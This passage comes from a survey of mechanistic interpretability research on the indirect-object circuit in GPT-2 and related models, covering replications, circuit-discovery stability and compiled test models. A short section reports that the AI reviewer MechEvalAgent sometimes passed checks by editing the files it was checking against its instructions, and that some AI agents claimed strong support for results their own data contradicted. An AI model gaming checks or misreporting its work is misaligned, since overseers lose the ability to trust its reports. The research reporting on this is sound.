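Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards with path patching, taking the replacement activations from similar sentences with three unrelated names. This identified the heads that directly affect the answer, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The final circuit has 26 heads of seven types. In the example sentence, the main ones operate in this order:

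1. At "went", previous-token heads record that the token before was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went", using the record from step 1. Both write information about where the first "John" was.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring that information to the end of the sentence.
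4. Name-mover heads, also at "to", use it to avoid both occurrences of "John". They attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", whereas ordinary induction would predict "went" after the second "John". A high prefix-matching score would identify the induction heads but wouldn't measure what they contribute to this task.

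The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, quotes a regression that predicts the logit difference from the two signals, with weights of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name.

The other two types of head complicate the account. Negative name movers attend to the right name and make it less likely. One of the two negative name movers is head 7 in layer 10, which *Copy Suppression* examined. Backup name movers do little until the main name movers are removed, and then take over. When Wang and colleagues removed all three main ones, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

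### How well the circuit explains the model

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, which they describe as 87% faithfulness. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1. Faithfulness alone would favour the simpler circuit, although it omits heads that the model can clearly use.

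They therefore added a test of completeness. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. Removing the main name movers from both, for example, shows whether the circuit also contains their replacements. The circuit passed when K was a random set or a whole type of head. When the researchers searched for the worst K, however, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves the MLPs in place without explaining them, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

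Other researchers have still adopted the task as a standard test because the answer is a single token, the templates make it easy to vary one thing at a time, and there is a published circuit to compare with. It is a harder test than induction because several types of head have to work together on grammatical English. But the circuit is well known, so an AI agent that appears to discover it may be remembering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit's main types of head, although it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

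### The same algorithm with different heads in Pythia

Wang and colleagues looked only briefly at a second model, GPT-2 medium. A few heads directly affected its output too, but not all of them attended to the two names.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, made a much broader comparison using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints of each saved over 300 billion training tokens. For larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, they tested only behaviour. Besides identifying indirect objects, the tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each task and checkpoint, they used an automated method to estimate the importance of every connection, then kept the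 smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the model's performance.

Name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion training tokens at every model size, as the model improved on the indirect-object task or just before. Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance hardly changed.

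To check whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues calculated a percentage for each of three links in the circuit:

(effect of heads of the expected type) / (effect of all heads that could act there)

| Link | Expected heads |
|---|---|
| To the output | Name-mover and copy-suppression heads |
| To the name movers | S-inhibition heads |
| To the S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads |

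In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the first percentage was above 70% and the others were generally above 50%. None of these percentages shifted dramatically once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

The circuit differed in some ways from GPT-2 small's and between model sizes. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while larger models did. Copy-suppression heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia. By the time these heads act, both names are already likely, and the heads suppress the one that has occurred more often.

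This is good evidence that the types of head persist within a family, but the criteria were fairly loose. For the third link, a head could qualify with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, though the researchers also inspected attention patterns. They followed the algorithm through training only for the indirect-object task. Because the Pythia models share a dataset and training setup, the study can't show whether a model trained on different data or with a different setup would develop the same circuit.

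### Different main heads in three other models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared models with more varied histories by applying the screen-and-ablate recipe to the indirect-object task in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. All three assign the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts. Xu selected heads by four attention patterns and mean-ablated each group. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, counting an answer as correct only if the right name is more probable than every other token.

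| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 90.4 | 87.8 | 58.6 |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Top 5 name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random control for name-mover | +2.7 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
| Top 5 S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random control for S-inhibition | −4.4 | −6.6 | −10.6 |

The heads whose removal did the most damage differed by model: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-mover heads in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the recipe, but not the circuit, carries over to new models. The random controls, each averaged over ten draws, support most of these contrasts. The exception is OLMo's name movers, whose effect is within one standard deviation (8.8 points) of the control's. Xu gives no such control for the largest effect in the table, the 82-point drop in Pythia. But removing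 the same heads didn't change Pythia's accuracy on the task about years, so the drop was not just the result of general damage to the model.

The models look more alike when measured by logit difference. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE barely changed its accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads matter in all three models on at least one measure. OLMoE's accuracy is hard to interpret because on about 41% of prompts the model ranks a function word or punctuation mark above both names. Removing previous-token heads raised its accuracy by 26 points, but the model may have become better at choosing between the names or just less likely to continue with a word like "the".

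A group ablation also can't distinguish a different algorithm from the same algorithm with different backups. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name movers has little effect, so this test would make them look unimportant even though they normally produce the answer. Something similar may be true of Pythia. Removing its name-mover heads did no harm, and removing its S-inhibition heads caused a 33-point drop, but removing both groups caused a 53-point drop and made the wrong name slightly more likely than the right one. Still, Pythia seems to depart from the original circuit at an earlier step. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads matter because induction heads use their output, yet removing Pythia's induction heads had almost no effect. Pythia's previous-token heads must contribute in some other way, or through induction heads too weak to pass Xu's threshold.

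Xu reports that GPT-2 with 124 million parameters fails the task, with 13% accuracy. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because the model Xu used has the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 small but was trained on different data.

### Three more tasks

Xu repeated the procedure on the task about years, on continuing sequences such as days of the week, and on recalling which of two people lives in which city. Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main type of head with a comparable effect. This exaggerates the variety, because combinations with the same main type of head still count as different if their effect sizes differ. On the city task, for example, previous-token heads were the most damaging group in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points.

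In Pythia, the attention screen for the city task selected five heads whose removal raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of them attended mainly to the first token, and removing any one of the five raised accuracy. When Xu excluded heads that attend mainly to the first token and selected again, removing the new group lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where several such heads help with the task. Ablating heads individually is a better check than a general rule about which attention patterns to exclude.

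Previous-token heads were the most damaging group for OLMoE on all three extra tasks, though on the task about years the margin was small, at 6.0 points against 4.6 for the task's own heads. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may generally build on previous-token heads, but this hypothesis comes from only one such model.

### Looking for the circuit in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters, which was about 96% accurate on their prompts. They used sentences with three names because they found two-name sentences too easy to be informative. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and Lauren and Isaac then give someone a necklace. The model should name Lucas as the recipient.

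Mamba has no attention heads to classify, so the researchers looked for the layers that need to move information between positions. They blocked this movement in every layer by feeding in activations from an altered prompt, then restored it one layer at a time, choosing the most helpful layer at each step, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, and layer 39 was always restored first.

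Patching inside layer 39 showed that its convolution moves information about each name one position forward before the state stores it. Studies of induction in Mamba found the same one-token delay on random sequences and artificial recall tasks, and the layer 39 result shows that it also occurs in ordinary sentences.

The researchers then averaged the layer's input for each name. By subtracting one name's average and adding another's, they changed the answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the fourth and fifth, where names occur for the second time, were much less compatible with them. The model therefore seems to mark repeated names before layer 39. The layer's own convolution can't be what marks them, because in this model it reaches back only two positions.

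The first half of the GPT-2 circuit also marks repeated names, so the result is compatible with a shared algorithm. But Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out how Mamba marks the names or how its later layers decode the answer. They showed that patching and automated circuit discovery work on Mamba, not that Mamba has the same circuit as GPT-2.

### Necessary but not specific

A circuit that recurs in many models could still reveal little about the task if the same components support everything else the models do. Li and Subramani tested for this on six tasks, including indirect objects, addition and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest estimated importance. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half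 of the examples.

The circuits were consistent within a task. At the median, they covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single example. Li and Subramani then measured two further properties:

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

specificity gap = (drop from removing the task's own circuit) − (average drop from removing other tasks' circuits)

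Suppose a model scores 90% on a task, 80% without random components, 20% without the task's circuit, and 22% on average without another task's circuit. Necessity is high, at (80 − 20)/90, or 0.67. But removing the task's own circuit lowers the score by 70 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 68 on average, so the specificity gap is only 2 points. The circuit is hardly more important to this task than circuits found for unrelated ones, so its high necessity doesn't show that it explains how the model performs this task in particular.

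The real results were similar, with an average necessity of 0.56 and a specificity gap of 0.7 points. Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. A second method of estimating importance gave a larger specificity gap of 5.4 points, but a much lower necessity of 0.11.

Matched random controls can't show whether a circuit is specific to one task. They show that the circuit matters more than other components, which is also true of components that every task needs. Testing for specificity requires a second task, and Xu's results allow a rough version of this test. Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads lowered scores by 58 points on sequences and 38 on cities, so those heads are not specific to either task.

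Unlike the circuit in GPT-2 small, Li and Subramani's circuits include many whole MLP blocks. These made up more than 90% of the circuits in the Gemma models and 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing such large components predictably damages many tasks, so this damage is weaker evidence about circuits made only of attention heads. But tasks can also share attention heads. Li and Subramani cite work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on GPT-2 medium, in which the indirect-object circuit shared 78% of its heads with a circuit for identifying an object's colour. The two tasks might share an algorithm, or they might only need the same general-purpose heads.

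By contrast, circuits made of individual MLP neurons had a specificity gap of 29.4 points but covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a typical example. The indirect-object task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy at all, perhaps because the task depends mostly on attention heads.

### Component, head type or algorithm

Individual heads can change roles even within one training run, so we shouldn't expect this circuit to carry over head by head. The types of head do carry over well within the Pythia family. Across families, Xu found heads with the expected attention patterns in every model, but their importance varied too much to assume that a name mover in a new model matters as much as it does in GPT-2 small.

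The algorithm may carry over most widely, but "discard the repeated name and output the other" is close to a restatement of the task, and almost any model that succeeds will fit that description. A more specific claim is that the model relies on repetition rather than grammar. Wang and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by repeating the right name as well. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. But the test needs only a model's predictions, so researchers could run it on Pythia, OLMo and Mamba, and a model that made no extra errors would probably be using a different algorithm.

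## How much a circuit changes when the analysis is repeated

Researchers traced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. Many later studies instead use circuit discovery, an automated procedure that scores a model's components or connections and returns a circuit. Automation makes it easy to repeat the analysis on the same trained model with different prompts or settings, and the second circuit often differs a good deal from the first.

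### From scores to a circuit

Circuit discovery usually treats a model as a graph, in which an edge runs from each component to every later component that can read its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a prompt x and a corrupted version x′ with a different right answer. Score each edge by activation patching.
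2. If that would take too long, estimate the scores from gradients instead.
3. Average each edge's score over many pairs of prompts.
4. Apply a cut-off, for example by keeping the 200 edges with the largest averages, ignoring their signs.

The score in step 1 is

S_e = Y(x) − Y(x, with edge e carrying its value from x′)

where Y measures the behaviour, for instance as a logit difference. Exact scores need two runs of the model for every edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts on GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates them:

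S_e ≈ (a_e(x) − a_e(x′)) · ∂Y/∂a_e

Here a_e is what the edge carries, and the gradient ∂Y/∂a_e, calculated on x, is the rate at which Y changes with a_e. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every edge at once. These estimates are exact only if Y changes at a constant rate between the two prompts, which it generally doesn't.

A common refinement, EAP-IG ("integrated gradients"), averages the gradient over several steps along a straight line between the two prompts' input vectors. Wu and colleagues propose another, CEAP, which weights the gradient at each step by how much the edge's value changes in that step.

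Suppose an edge carries 0 on the corrupted prompt, 1 at the halfway point and 10 on the original. Y depends only on this edge, and rises by 5 per unit before the halfway point and by 1 per unit after it.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 5 × 1 + 1 × 9 | 14 |
| EAP | 1 × 10 | 10 |
| EAP-IG, two steps | (5 + 1)/2 × 10 | 30 |
| CEAP, two steps | 5 × 1 + 1 × 9 | 14 |

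EAP-IG does worst in this invented case because it weights both halves equally, even though the edge's value barely changes in the first half. It performs well on real models, and Wu and colleagues describe it as the best existing method.

### How a cut-off magnifies small differences

In another invented example, a researcher scores five edges on two samples of prompts and keeps the top three each time.

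| Edge | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| R | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| S | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| T | 0.05 | 0.04 |

No score changes by more than 0.03, but the first circuit contains edges P, Q and R, and the second contains P, Q and S. They share two of the four edges found in either, so their Jaccard index is 0.50, even though each contains two thirds of the other's edges. If two circuits of equal size have an index of J, each contains a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of the other's edges. That fraction is 89% for an index of 0.8 and 72% for an index of 0.56.

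Two circuits of different sizes can't have an index of 1. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit, their index is only 0.10.

### Resampling and rewording the prompts

The 2026 conference version of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured variation at each stage of this procedure. It first used exact scores for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and greater-than, the task about years. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

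Much of this variation should average out. With 100 independent prompts, the error in an edge's average score is about a tenth of the standard deviation, so even if the standard deviation is as large as the mean, the average will be accurate to within about 10%. This is enough to tell a strong edge from a weak one, but not to rank similar edges near the cut-off.

The researchers then ran EAP-IG repeatedly, with varied prompts, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. In a bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated fresh datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits.

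| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
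| Verb agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The paper's overall averages are 0.561 for the bootstrap and 0.799 for paraphrasing, but the two averages cover different tasks. For the five combinations with both results, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrasing.

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did. This may be because the bootstrap circuits were much worse to begin with. On the indirect-object task, the Llama bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66–69% of prompts, compared with 15–22% for the circuits from fresh or paraphrased prompts. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of resampling.

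### Changing the settings

The method's settings can change a circuit even more than the prompts do. On greater-than in the instruction-trained Llama, EAP-IG returned 28 edges when it replaced activations with their average. When the researchers used activations from the corrupted prompt instead, they got 16 edges, and the reported Jaccard index of 0.571 implies that all 16 were in the first circuit. When they also combined scores by median instead of sum, they got 10 edges, only three of them in the first circuit, and the Jaccard index fell to 0.086. Yet the three circuits differed from the full model about equally often, on 19–20% of prompts.

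On the indirect-object task, the overlap between settings fell as low as 0.071, or one shared edge. But these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave the wrong output on at least 69% of prompts, so they explained the model poorly whichever edges they contained.

Even when every setting varied, the choice of edges was far from random. In 330 analyses of greater-than in GPT-2 small, the procedure selected only 464 of the 32,491 edges at least once, but only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The procedure was much better at excluding most of the model than at identifying which of the remaining edges belonged in the circuit.

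The researchers tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. In the table, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement meets this standard. A fixed threshold is useful for prompting people to report stability at all, but it needs to be read alongside the circuit's size and faithfulness, because replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.71 and a "circuit" that always included the whole model would score 1.

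*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* warned in 2024 that the way researchers ablate a model affects how good a circuit looks. They must choose what units to use, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. They must also choose whether to remove information or restore it, and whether to target the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier circuit studies each used a different combination of these choices. The researchers who found the indirect-object circuit specified it as particular edges but tested it by ablating whole heads.

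### One task analysed 15,840 ways

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested, on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion if they chose different but defensible settings. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and took every option from a published implementation. The options covered how to score edges, how to ablate and corrupt, how to measure performance, where to put the cut-off, and which prompts to use. One scoring method crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

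The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04, but this mostly reflects how many edges each combination kept, which ranged from 10 to 10,000. Mahale's counts imply that one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs. Those pairs could not have scored above 0.04 even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one.

A better test is whether the circuits support the same conclusion. Mahale turned each one into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the part of the model most involved (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class. The flip rate is the probability that two analyses lead to different statements:

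F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of analyses and n_c the number that lead to statement c. If six analyses out of ten gave one statement and four gave another, F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53.

The actual flip rate was 73.2%. The two most common statements described a large circuit mainly in the early layers (41% of analyses) and a small circuit mainly in the late layers (28%). Standardising the performance measure reduced the flip rate more than standardising any other choice, but only to 59.4%.

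| Comparison | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |

Among circuits of equal size, discovered circuits are clearly more consistent than random ones. They seem less consistent when all sizes are pooled, because every random circuit of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model, so all such circuits produce the same statement. Even when two analyses discovered circuits with the same number of edges, they disagreed 27.1% of the time about which layers were most involved. This is the study's most worrying figure, because neither the size of the circuits nor the wording about size can explain it.

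The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Different circuits that perform alike

Circuits with different edges could still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again, after which the model had to produce the target. The researchers kept the task the same but used rare words in some sets of prompts and common words in others.

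The study used ACDC, a circuit-discovery method that removes edges one at a time and leaves out any whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. It applied ACDC to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions: four bands of word frequency and a mixture of all four. Three fresh samples for each combination of model and condition gave 75 circuits.

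| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Changing the words' frequency changed the circuit little more than drawing a new sample from the same frequency band did. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for rare and common words shared only about half their edges. Because a new sample alone produces most of that difference, it is not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

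The circuits also performed alike. A circuit was about as accurate on another sample from its band as on its own sample, with the ratio of the two accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017. Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one condition. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in the condition where ACDC had found the extra edges, and by 73.3 points in the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only one point. The extra edges are useful for copying in general, and ACDC seems to choose somewhat arbitrarily among several that would work.

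In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. Heads with the usual induction pattern, the best-understood part of the mechanism, were concentrated among the components common to all five conditions, so they are the most likely to be found again when the analysis is repeated. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 of these heads were common to every condition.

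In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer words, while circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of edges in the circuits for rarer words. Accuracy also depended on the method of ablation. When the researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts, accuracy in the three largest models fell almost to zero.

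The result also depends on how strictly researchers test a circuit. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them. In Pythia-1.4B, this looser test raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions from about 12% to about 97%. Researchers who used it would have concluded that the circuit was almost perfect, though it lacked most of the necessary edges.

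### Whether the circuits fail on the same prompts

Mahale disputes that differing circuits are interchangeable, because they succeed on different prompts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Mahale's circuits matched on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015.

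Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. But the circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy, and at that level chance alone would produce agreement on about 79–92%. The circuits therefore get a similar number of prompts right, but there is little sign that they fail on the same ones.

Mahale's figure is also an imperfect test. About a third of the circuits in that study had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were about 51% accurate, close to guessing between two names. Circuits that can't do the task won't be interchangeable with ones that can. Kappa stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits too, but a nearly adequate circuit's failures may depend on which minor edges are missing, even if the main computation is the same.

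The evidence for a common mechanism is stronger in the copying study, where the researchers used one discovery method, required reasonable accuracy and tested edges from one condition in the others. They also trained small transformers in which two rules relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. Nobody has yet shown that circuits found with very different settings, as in Mahale's study, share the same mechanism.

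### Noise, templates and awkward ratios

Some of the variation comes from the scoring method, so better methods can reduce it. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from a pool of about 10,000 and ran both EAP-IG and CEAP on each sample, keeping sentence templates separate. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped from sample to sample at least as much as EAP-IG's did. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

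More precise scoring does not stop circuits from changing with the prompt's wording, since GPT-2 small's verb-agreement circuits for different templates hardly overlapped even with CEAP. The overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts leaves out verb agreement, so it does not contradict this result. Averaging can also hide the effect of wording. If half of every dataset uses one template and half another, the averaged circuit may be very stable without accurately describing how the model handles either.

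Training models with far fewer non-zero weights did not clearly help. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks, which suggests that the models reused the same parts across tasks.

Wu and colleagues are less worried by large differences in faithfulness between individual prompts. They define faithfulness as

Φ = Q_circuit / Q_model

where Q is the change in the model's preference between the corrupted and original prompts, and they measure unfaithfulness as |1 − Φ|. If Q is 0.01 for the full model and 0.21 for the circuit, unfaithfulness is 20, although the circuit is off by only 0.20. For one sentence, the value was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 with more. Such extremes mostly occurred where the full model itself had hardly any preference, so it makes sense to report the absolute difference as well as the ratio.

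### Rerunning whole studies

All these experiments change the analysis on purpose. Rerunning a study can also show that the original never supported its conclusion. When Bai and colleagues reran interpretability projects with their AI agent, MechEvalAgent, the circuit score came out at 0.72 instead of 0.66. The error was fairly harmless, since the corrected result was better.

Other problems were more damaging. An AI agent studying how models handle unanswerable questions claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. Another agent, asked to replicate the indirect-object circuit, concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, but its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. On average, it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Both conclusions contradicted the projects'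 own results, so a reader could have caught the errors by checking them against the control or the baseline, without rerunning anything.

These examples come from research by AI agents and may not be typical of published papers. The human-written projects also had problems. For example, one was missing code for two reported analyses, and another had a notebook file that would not open.

Human reviewers applied the same checklist and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others. Running the code raised its agreement with the reviewers from about 45% to above 80%. But only one person reviewed each project, and all the reviewers were study authors. MechEvalAgent also sometimes justified a pass by editing the files it was checking, though its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

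### Greater-than by another method

Replicating a result with a different method is a harder test than rerunning the code, because two methods are less likely to produce the same error. Studying the greater-than task in 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons in GPT-2 small's MLPs that collectively make years after the starting year more likely and earlier years less likely. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried to replicate this finding with a different method, a cross-layer transcoder. This is a separate network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of features, few of which are active at once.

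Goodfire's transcoder had 589,824 features. The researchers selected the most influential ones for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then measured how each feature affected every possible ending as the starting year varied.

The repeated analysis found features that broadly resembled the original neurons, promoting later years and suppressing earlier ones. But the feature that most strongly promoted "18" favoured high numbers, especially above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it could wrongly promote 62 after a start of 90. Some features were active for only a narrow range of years, and one only for year 11. Others promoted even numbers or multiples of 5, and an influential one promoted small numbers.

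The result is a partial replication, supporting the claim that GPT-2 small promotes later years through its MLPs, but not the claim that it does so with a few neurons that each compare numbers across the whole range. The model might instead combine many narrow rules. However, selecting features on one prompt from 1711 would tend to pick out those specific to 11, and the researchers chose the clearest examples by hand. They acknowledge that more prompts might give a cleaner circuit. They also measured only each feature's direct effect on the output and did not ablate the features, so their analysis can't show which ones the model needs.

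### When the published answer is uncertain

Replication is a weak test if the original finding was unclear. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* gave an AI agent the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent seemed to do fairly well when judged by its agreement with the original papers, but a simpler system that looked at a fixed set of results and could not design experiments did about equally well.

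Some disagreements cast doubt on the published labels. Tigges and colleagues had called head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label might still be right for the indirect-object prompts, but it is too broad to describe the head in general.

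Results can also agree because the agent remembers the answer. The agent's model, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit without running an experiment. To test whether the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it was not working from memory alone. Below that level its accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that it remembered the answers or that it could still detect the pattern in the partly scrambled data.

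The researchers propose a test that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. They swapped the QK weights of each pair of heads, then separately the OV weights, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They used these measurements to score, from −1 to 1, how much closer heads were to others with the same label than to heads with different labels. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28.

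The published labels therefore capture something real, though the groups are far from sharply separated. Heads in different layers also receive different inputs, so swapping them could disrupt the model even if they perform the same function. The test checks only whether the grouping makes sense, so a coherent group could still have the wrong description.

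## Test models built around a known circuit

Nobody knows the correct circuit in a naturally trained network, so when two discovery methods disagree, either or both could be wrong. Researchers have often used hand-traced circuits, such as the indirect-object circuit, as a substitute. But that circuit failed the strictest version of its discoverers' own completeness test, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency. The alternative is to build a model whose circuit is known in advance and check whether a method finds it.

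### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

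One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

1. An MLP marks each position with 1 if its token is "x" and 0 if not.
2. An attention head averages the marks over the current and earlier positions.

For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

To compile a program, Tracr represents it as a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It uses hand-written templates to turn each operation into an MLP or an attention head, and assigns these to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. It then reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable and writes out the weight matrices. The model for this program has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

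Unlike in trained networks, most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. A discovery method could do well on compiled models by exploiting these properties, which real language models lack. RASP also can't express a computation that only makes some tokens more or less likely, as many circuits in language models do.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training penalised changes to any layer's output. The model in the example still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It had apparently switched from using a separate dimension for each possible target position to storing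 the position as a single number. The compiler's description of the circuit was therefore no longer exactly right. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, start from an untrained transformer and use gradient descent to make it compute its answers in the same way as a program. Their method is called strict interchange intervention training:

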